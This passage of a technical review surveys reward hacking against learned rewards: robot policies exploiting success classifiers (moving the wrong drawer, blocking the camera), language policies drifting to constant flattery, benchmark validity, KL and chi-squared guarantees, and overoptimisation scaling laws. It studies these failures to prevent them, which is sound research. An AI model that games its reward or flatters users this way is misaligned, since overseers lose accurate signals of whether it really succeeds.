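Luo and colleagues instead removed the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the frames again and gave them to Robometer. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed its arm in front of an unchanged cabinet. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes kept nearly the same score.

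Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the real robot, wrong-object failures were 10.8% instead of 24.2%, with similar success. In the stacking placement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, the policy no longer built any, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the gain came from the reset.

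Two simpler repairs failed. The first subtracted the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the real instruction, but this ranked wrong-object failures above successes. The second gave no reward if any object the instruction didn't name moved by more than 1 mm. The robot nudged another drawer further than that in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

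Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on 384 simulated attempts labelled by outcome, including many by policies that had trained on learned rewards. In the second study, training a policy on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points, nearly twice the gain from Robometer, and did not increase wrong-object failures. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models need examples of near-misses, but the classifier requires the labelling that a general-purpose reward model was supposed to avoid.

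Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back and redraw the scene. The robot's improvement came from policies trained in simulation, so a robot that learns entirely in the real world can't use the method directly. The method also addresses only one kind of error. For example, a gripper that hovers convincingly over the correct handle would look the same after the reset. Because the reward model never receives images of what happened to the other objects, a robot that knocked over a glass on the way to the drawer would lose no reward.

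### Does benchmark accuracy predict the results of language-model training?

Developers of language models often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, which typically measures how often the reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) regard a full training run with the reward model as the best test, but far too expensive for routine use (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*). Benchmarks are therefore useful only if they predict the results of that training.

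Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested this with 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where the true reward is simply whether the answer is correct. A policy wrote 1,024 answers to each problem, and each reward model picked the best from samples of increasing size. Kim and colleagues summarised the result as

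$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, $f$ is the true reward when a perfect judge picks the answer, and $g$ is the true reward when the reward model picks it. The value of $\gamma$ is 0 when the reward model chooses as well as the perfect judge. With one of the two policies tested, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 across the 14 reward models. Kim and colleagues call $\gamma$ the degree of over-optimisation, but it can be high even if the true reward never falls, so it is closer to a measure of how much true reward the policy loses when the reward model replaces the perfect judge.

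They then built 16 versions of a benchmark from the same problems to find which version's scores best tracked $\gamma$. For the same policy, the table gives $r^2$, the share of variation in $\gamma$ that the benchmark score accounts for.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from the same GPT-4 | 0.18 |
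| One from GPT-4o, in three styles | One from GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.41 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row copies the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and its scores were almost useless for this purpose. The correct solutions, written by humans, skip steps and are much shorter than the wrong answers, so a reward model can do well just by scoring short answers highly. One small reward model got 95% on this version. When GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step, the same model got 20%, and it was the worst of the 14 at picking answers. As with the drawer, most of the benchmark's comparisons were easy for reasons unrelated to the mistakes that matter.

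The evidence is less clear for PPO training. The best versions of the benchmark had an $r^2$ above 0.83 with PPO results, while a version that tracked $\gamma$ almost perfectly had an $r^2$ of only 0.74. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law and warn against designing benchmarks only to match $\gamma$. That conclusion seems too strong for these results. For the policy in the table, accuracy after PPO ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2% across ten reward models, compared with 26.2% to 56.2% for best-of-64 across all 14. With so little variation in PPO accuracy, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be noise.

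Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, created the errors themselves. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping different fractions of the labels. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they compared accuracy on RewardBench with the fraction of the possible improvement that a policy achieved,

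$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}})-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimising the proxy reward and the true reward with the same settings. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is clearly informative here, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

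These correlations are probably higher than they would be for real reward models. Random label flips spread errors over all kinds of answers, so almost any test set will reveal them, whereas Robometer's errors were concentrated in one kind of failure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's outputs differ from those in the benchmark, which is a good reason to test on the policy's own outputs. When Wen and colleagues tried this, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The random flips may also explain this mixed result, because testing on the policy's outputs has little advantage when errors are equally common in all kinds of answers.

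The quality of the answers mattered more. For best-of-n, the most predictive tests compared middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, they compared very good answers with middling ones, presumably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers. A benchmark full of obviously bad answers is therefore least useful for predicting the results of PPO, which optimises most strongly against the reward model.

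Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, which gives another way to find hidden errors. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with each of two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

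On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's were made for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. Across all the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's later performance. When a choice counted as correct only if the reason was also right, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96.

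That improvement is large, but it rests on a small group of related models, two of which the team had trained specifically to give better reasons. The models' accuracy on the first benchmark ranged only from about 73% to 76%, and noise can easily hide a real correlation in so narrow a range. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged the match, so the measure might partly reflect similarity to Gemini. The comparison of the two original models avoids some of these problems and shows that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal results.

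Better benchmarks help more with best-of-n selection, where the reward model picks the best of several responses, than with PPO training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built mostly from unpublished prompts, with one correct answer and three wrong ones for most questions. Its scores track best-of-n performance well but are only a partial guide to performance after PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports weaker links. Its rankings had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two comparable benchmarks had lower correlations with both.

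A benchmark score also doesn't account for the policy being trained. Malik and colleagues found that performance after training can fall sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different families of base model, even if the reward model has a high score. The best reward model for one policy may therefore be a poor choice for another, and a score for the reward model alone can't show this. Luo and colleagues' check accounts for the policy because it scores attempts by the policy about to be trained.

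## When does low error in a learned reward guarantee good behaviour?

Low average error by itself guarantees good behaviour only if the reward model's data contain a reasonable share of everything the policy can do. Otherwise, a guarantee needs another condition, usually a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point. Several groups have proved such guarantees, but some of their assumptions fit success classifiers much better than others.

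### Error and regret

Let $d$ be the distribution that the reward model's data come from, $r$ the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. The *expected error* is

$$\varepsilon = E_{y\sim d}\,|\hat r(y) - r(y)|.$$

The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ is how far its average true reward, $J(\pi)$, falls below that of the best available policy $\pi^*$, or $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a regret of 1 means that $\pi$ always fails at a task that $\pi^*$ always completes.

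Low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation, a result that Luo and colleagues credit to Fluri and colleagues (2025). A little algebra shows why, and also when low error is enough. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average learned reward. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$, any true advantage of $\pi^*$ must come from errors:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; E_{\pi^*}[r - \hat r] + E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r].$$

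The first term is how much the reward model underrates the best policy's outcomes, and the second is how much it overrates the trained policy's outcomes. If every outcome the policy can reach makes up at least a share $m$ of the data, the two terms sum to at most $\varepsilon/m$. So for a given dataset, a low enough error guarantees low regret.

However, $m$ can be tiny. Suppose 50% of the mug classifier's images show a correct placement, 49.9% show an ordinary failure, and 0.1% show a failure in which the arm blocks the camera's view of the coaster. The classifier scores them 0.98, 0.02 and 0.99. Its expected error is 0.021, and with a cut-off at 0.5 it classifies 99.9% of the images correctly. A test set of 1,000 images from the same source has a 37% chance of containing no blocked view. But if the robot can always block the camera, the highest-scoring policy does so every time. Its average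 score is 0.99, but it never succeeds, so its regret is 1.

No fixed error rate is safe for every dataset. A blocked view can outscore a correct placement only if the errors on the two add up to at least 1. Since blocked views are 0.1% of the data, this takes an expected error of at least 0.001, and anything lower is safe. If blocked views were one image in a million, the expected error would have to be below one in a million. If the data contained no blocked views, even an expected error of zero would not be safe.

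One easy improvement in this example would be to include more blocked views in the data. If they made up 5% of the images, the same classifier would have an expected error of 0.069, and its developers would probably notice the problem.

### Rewards that can never come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is nearly impossible for a learned reward to be wrong in places yet never mislead a policy. They call two rewards *hackable* over a set of policies if switching from one policy to another can raise the average of one reward while lowering the average of the other. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

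The main result of "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" covers the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random. Over that set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same condition applies when the set is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

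The result depends heavily on whether the policy can act at random. In one of the paper's examples, cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are each worth 1 under the true reward, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. They can if the robot is allowed to act at random. Always cleaning just the attic earns 1 under both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic half the time, earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

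Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies with some variety, there are pairs of rewards that are unhackable but not equivalent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers a set of only two policies, the reference policy and the policy optimal for the learned reward, and proves that its learned reward is unhackable on that set.

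Every realistic success classifier fails the strict test. Suppose a classifier gives 0.97 to one correct placement, 0.93 to another and 0.02 to failures. A policy that always reaches the second placement averages 0.93 and never fails. A policy that reaches the first placement 98% of the time and otherwise fails averages 0.95. The slightly worse policy scores higher, so the rewards are hackable, but the success rate is only two percentage points lower. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. They conclude that in practice designers have to limit either the policies or the optimisation.

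### What a KL limit costs a policy

The usual way to limit a policy is to penalise or cap its KL divergence from the reference policy. How much protection does this give against a false success that the reference policy produces with probability $p$?

If a policy produces false successes with probability $p$, the smallest change in KL divergence that makes it produce only false successes is to scale up their probabilities in proportion. Each false success is then $1/p$ times as likely as before, so the log-ratio inside the KL divergence is always $\log(1/p)$. The divergence is therefore also $\log(1/p)$, which is 6.9 nats for $p = 0.001$.

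Partial exploitation costs much less. To raise the share of false successes from $p$ to $a$, the policy has to move at least

$$a\log\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.001$, reaching 10% costs 0.37 nats, reaching 50% costs 2.8, and reaching 90% costs 5.9.

A limit of $K$ nats thus prevents a policy from producing only false successes if their initial probability is below $e^{-K}$. Suppose a robot really succeeds in 10% of attempts at first. Perfect success requires 2.3 nats, so a limit of 3 nats allows it. In the worst case, the same limit would also let false successes with an initial probability of $p = 0.001$ rise to about 53%, so the protection is weak. If false successes start out more common than real ones, which seems likely for a robot that starts with random movements, any limit loose enough to allow perfect success also allows a policy that produces only false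 successes.

Importantly, $p$ is the probability of the whole class of false successes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings of tokens that a language reward model would overrate. Producing their highest-scoring string just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise a policy's average reward by less than 0.03, because the original model would essentially never write that string. But if one response in ten already flatters the user, a policy can move to constant flattery with a divergence of only 2.3 nats.

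Low error and a KL limit together give a guarantee. Suppose the true and learned rewards both lie between 0 and 1, and the expected error under the reference policy is $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the error is 1 on a share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes and 0 elsewhere, so the formula above, with $p = \varepsilon$, caps the average error after training. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a limit of 1 nat, the cap is 0.22. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one in a million lowers the cap to about 0.095, while keeping the original $\varepsilon$ and tightening the limit to 0.1 nats lowers it to 0.04. For this guarantee, a tighter limit therefore helps more than a much better reward model, though it also leaves less room to improve. The error rate must be measured on the reference policy's own attempts, so one measured on an operator's images doesn't support the guarantee.

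Higuchi and colleagues analyse the penalty version in a simplified case. Inputs follow a normal distribution, and a small neural network has to learn a reward that has an upper limit and depends on one hidden direction. Lowering the penalty $\beta$ increases the reward the policy could gain but also increases the harm from the network's errors, so their guarantee is useful only for a certain range of $\beta$. This range shrinks when the fitting procedure uses an imperfect proxy to decide which examples matter most.

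### Correlation and the chi-squared distance

A different measure of distance gives a more informative guarantee. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

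Their theorem covers any policy that stays within the states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\hat J$ is the average proxy reward, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's for each state and action, averaged under the new policy, minus 1. In words, the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus a penalty that grows with the new policy's distance from the reference policy and shrinks as the proxy improves.

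This also works as a low-error guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the two rewards is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The earlier mug policy, which tilted the mug in 2% of its attempts before training, illustrates the theorem. Its scores correlate with true success at 0.89.

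| $\beta$ | True success | Guaranteed by the theorem | KL divergence (nats) | $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71% | 53% | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.13 | 76% | 59% | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 56% | 2.2 | 9.4 |
| 0.02 | 29% | 28% | 2.8 | 25 |
| Only tilted mugs | 0% | None | 3.9 | 49 |

The guarantee peaks at the same $\beta$ as true success and then falls with it, while the proxy reward keeps rising. A developer could use the guarantee to decide how far to train if they had labels for enough of the reference policy's attempts to estimate the correlation.

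The last two columns show why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared to KL. As $\beta$ falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and tilted mugs come to dominate, KL divergence rises by about a quarter, while chi-squared more than doubles. A policy that concentrates entirely on outcomes with total initial probability $p$ has a chi-squared divergence of $1/p - 1$. For $p = 0.001$, this is 999, compared with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages rare outcomes much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

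They tested this on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. With the best penalty strength for each method, median true reward was 16.9 with chi-squared and 16.8 with KL, compared with 16.4 for the reference policy and 9.2 with no penalty. The methods differed mainly in reliability. When a separate judge compared the trained models' responses with the reference policy's, the chi-squared runs won 52% to 54% of the time. The KL runs won 12% to 54% of the time, because one of the five ended in reward hacking. One bad run in five is weak evidence that chi-squared is safer. They also used the true reward to choose the penalty strengths, which a developer normally couldn't do because the true reward can't usually be measured.

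For robots, what the penalty compares may matter more. Language-model developers usually compare the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on the average difference in action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in true reward, whichever common divergence it uses, because small differences accumulate. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance at each step of moving its arm in front of the camera, where it then stays. Doubling this to 2% adds only about 0.004 nats per step to the divergence, but it raises the chance that the camera is blocked after 50 steps from 39% to 64%. A penalty on the difference in how often the two policies visit each state would measure this change directly.

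In four simulated tasks with hand-written proxies, penalties on visited states and actions worked better than penalties on action probabilities. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response. Nobody can calculate the visit frequencies exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator to estimate them. The safeguard therefore relies on a learned classifier, which can be inaccurate when the two distributions are far apart.

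The theorem suits a success classifier well if developers check the classifier's correlation with true success on the starting policy's own attempts. It gives no guarantee for states that the starting policy never visits, so it doesn't cover a robot that has to discover a completely new way of succeeding.

### Heavy-tailed errors

KL penalties can fail completely if the learned reward has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ as $t$ grows.

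Suppose a policy raises the probability of errors above 1,000 to one in a thousand, which adds about 1 or more to its average proxy reward. If the probability of an error exceeding $t$ was $1/t^3$ under the reference policy, the KL divergence from that policy is 0.013 nats. If it was $e^{-t}$, the divergence is 0.99 nats. With a heavy tail like $1/t^3$, the policy can shift to ever larger and rarer errors, and the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while their true reward is no better than the reference policy's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove only that such policies exist, and they say that training may not find them.

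The opposite result holds under stronger assumptions. If the error is independent of the true reward, the tails fall fast enough and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty eventually makes the true reward arbitrarily high. Independence is the doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors occur only in outputs of middling quality, where they vary widely but average zero. Choosing the highest-scoring outputs then selects middling ones with large positive errors, and the true reward returns to average.

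Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores that two open language reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. Since other experiments have found that true reward can fall as optimisation continues, they suspect that errors in practice depend on the true reward. That seems right for the robots described earlier, where the overrated outcomes were particular kinds of failure.

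Whether heavy tails can affect a success classifier depends on which form of its output serves as the reward:

- The probability $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be heavy-tailed.
- The log-probability has no lower limit but can't exceed 0. A policy can't collect enormous rewards from it, although one image that scores 0.000001 costs 13.8 and can outweigh many good steps.
- The log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which VICE uses, have no upper limit. They are 4.6 at $p = 0.99$ and 13.8 at $p = 0.999999$, although the probabilities are almost the same.

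In the earlier example of pushing a mug, the log-odds were $0.4(x-5)$ for a push of $x$ centimetres, so their tail is as heavy as the tail of the robot's push distances. An occasional slip that sends the mug across the room would earn a very high reward.

Capping the log-odds removes this risk. A cap can cause problems where extreme values are real, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent whose capped reward would no longer reflect huge gains and losses. The mug task doesn't have this problem, because once the mug is on the coaster, the outcome can't get much better. However, a cap doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, which happens in the mug table even though no score exceeds 0.95.

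### Coverage and pessimistic estimates

The regret inequality has one term for outcomes that the reward model underrates and another for outcomes it overrates. Pessimism removes the second. Suppose $r_{\text{low}}$ is a cautious estimate that never exceeds the true reward. A policy that maximises it can't profit from overrated outcomes, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; E_{\pi^*}[r - r_{\text{low}}].$$

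The data now have to *cover* only what a good policy does, meaning that they contain enough examples of that behaviour for the cautious estimate to be close to the truth. The people collecting the data don't have to anticipate every way a policy could fail.

For example, suppose response A beat a standard response in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and response B won its only comparison. B has the higher observed win rate, 100% against 90%. But the 95% lower confidence limit on the win rate is about 88% for A and 5% for B, so a pessimistic policy chooses A.

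*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), by Zhu and colleagues, studies rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. It constructs a case in which one noisy comparison can lead a policy that maximises the ordinary reward estimate to choose a wrong action. That policy's average loss stays above 0.1 as comparisons are added, while the loss of a policy based on a pessimistic estimate shrinks towards zero because the data cover the best action.

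Success classifiers are well placed on coverage, because people collect success images to show what a good policy should achieve, but they lack pessimism about unfamiliar images. The theorem also relies on fixed features, which make it possible to calculate a valid lower limit. A neural network learns its own features and only approximates such a limit, so how well pessimism works in practice has to be tested by experiment.

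The amount of data also affects how far it makes sense to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a reward model that learns from $M$ comparisons and a policy with a KL limit of $K$. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $q$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The average true gain over the reference policy is then at most

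$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the bound stops rising, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. With 300,000 comparisons, this threshold is 13.3 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 6.4 nats if only one in a thousand responses is relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as much data raises either threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

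These figures don't apply directly to a robot. If rewards are independent, comparing two responses gives no information about any others, whereas a classifier that has learned from one photograph of a mug on a coaster can usually recognise similar photographs. The model also leaves out systematic mistakes, such as treating a blocked view as a success, which more data of the same kind may never correct.

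### Agents that can reach almost anything

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an extremely capable optimiser in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, and the true reward lies between −1 and 1. The designer describes the true reward in a message of $k$ bits, so the proxy contains at most $k$ bits of information about it.

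Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between two reference points. The first is the best result available to a policy chosen with no information. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over. The second is the result of skilfully optimising a reward unrelated to what people want. They expect the second to be far worse, because a superintelligent agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary reward. In a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they interpret a catastrophic outcome as one that undoes benefits produced by past human activity.

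They show that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies more information than is practical. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable outcomes. This holds whether the reward is hand-written or learned.

A frozen success classifier is the kind of objective the theorem concerns, because it is a fixed reward that depends on outcomes. Its labels also contain little information. The 25 yes-or-no answers that helped a real arm learn to push a mug carried at most 25 bits. But that robot doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. An arm bolted to a table can reach only a narrow range of outcomes, and the mug ends up in the wrong place whether the arm moves at random or optimises the wrong reward. The theorem becomes relevant as agents gain the ability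 to bring about outcomes far outside those their designers have labelled. It also assumes that the reward stays fixed, so it doesn't directly cover a classifier that people keep correcting during training.

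## How does true performance change as optimisation against a learned reward increases?

True performance usually rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that two short formulas describe it well. The formulas help predict the peak, but they describe an average score, which can rise even as a particular kind of failure becomes more common.

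### A reward model in place of human judges

Plotting true reward throughout an optimisation run takes a very large number of judgements, and people are too expensive to supply them. Gao and colleagues instead let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, define what counts as good. Their experiment had four steps:

1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters, which had already learned from human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
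2. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team kept 10,000 for testing.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned to predict the preferred response from the other 90,000.
4. The team optimised the policy against each proxy, and the gold model scored the results.

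Gao and colleagues used two optimisers, best-of-n and PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted and scaled the gold scores, which represent true reward, so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1. A true reward of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than the starting policy's average.

The gold model both labels the data and scores the outcome, so any gap between the proxy and gold rewards comes from the proxy's own errors. The design leaves out labelling mistakes, like those of the evaluators who thought a robot hand was grasping an object when it wasn't.

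### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how much the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

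Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with a value of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a value of $\beta d$. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

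As an illustration with invented constants, take $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$ for best-of-n:

| Responses drawn ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.40 |

Ten draws give most of the available gain, and each draw after the 147th makes the chosen response worse on average. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, true performance peaks at 0.74, at a KL divergence of 55 nats.

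In Gao and colleagues' experiments, too, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to over-optimise, but its true performance peaked higher. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with $\log n$, whereas each reinforcement learning update builds on the last, and some of the movement may be unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. The two methods look much more alike when true performance is plotted against proxy reward instead.

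Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold reward well up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. No similar advance prediction supports the formula for reinforcement learning. That formula also can't be right near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ would fix this, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

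Other shapes are possible in principle. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four for best-of-n and similar methods: true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstand more optimisation. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in $\beta$ can shift the peak considerably because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. In the example above, raising $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.12 would move the peak from 55 nats to 20 and reduce its height from 0.74 to 0.54.

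More data also helped, although the constants followed a less regular trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher one.

The size of the policy had little effect on overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is surprising, because a larger policy might be expected to find more of the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that the formulas may break down once models are capable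 enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what retraining is worth. Suppose developers collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model in $k$ rounds, each covering a distance of $d/k$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is

$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

In the example, four rounds would raise the true reward at 55 nats from 0.74 to 1.76. Gao and colleagues did not test this. The estimate must fail for large $k$, because the infinite slope at the start implies unlimited gains from more frequent retraining.

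### Does a KL penalty prevent the fall?

In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold reward depended only on the distance reached. At a given distance, penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

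Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also found no benefit from a penalty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge, both without a penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Every run showed similar reward hacking.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a benefit that early stopping doesn't explain. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, and then compared the policies' responses with reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won.

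| Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty, the team's own method, steers training away from narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy would change the score a lot. Part of the advantage of both penalties may come from tuning, because the team searched for the best penalty strength at each size and the unpenalised runs had no such setting to tune.

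They also showed that true reward depends on more than distance from the starting policy. In one experiment, they periodically made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is now the penalty weight, so $i$ rounds multiply them by $\exp(ir/\beta)$. This gives the optimal policy for a fixed penalty of $\beta/i$. In practice, a small summarising model trained with resets won 78.1% of its comparisons, as judged by a gold model, while one trained with a carefully tuned fixed penalty won 62.2%. No fixed penalty weight matched the resets. Two training runs can therefore have the same theoretical optimum and still end with quite different true rewards.

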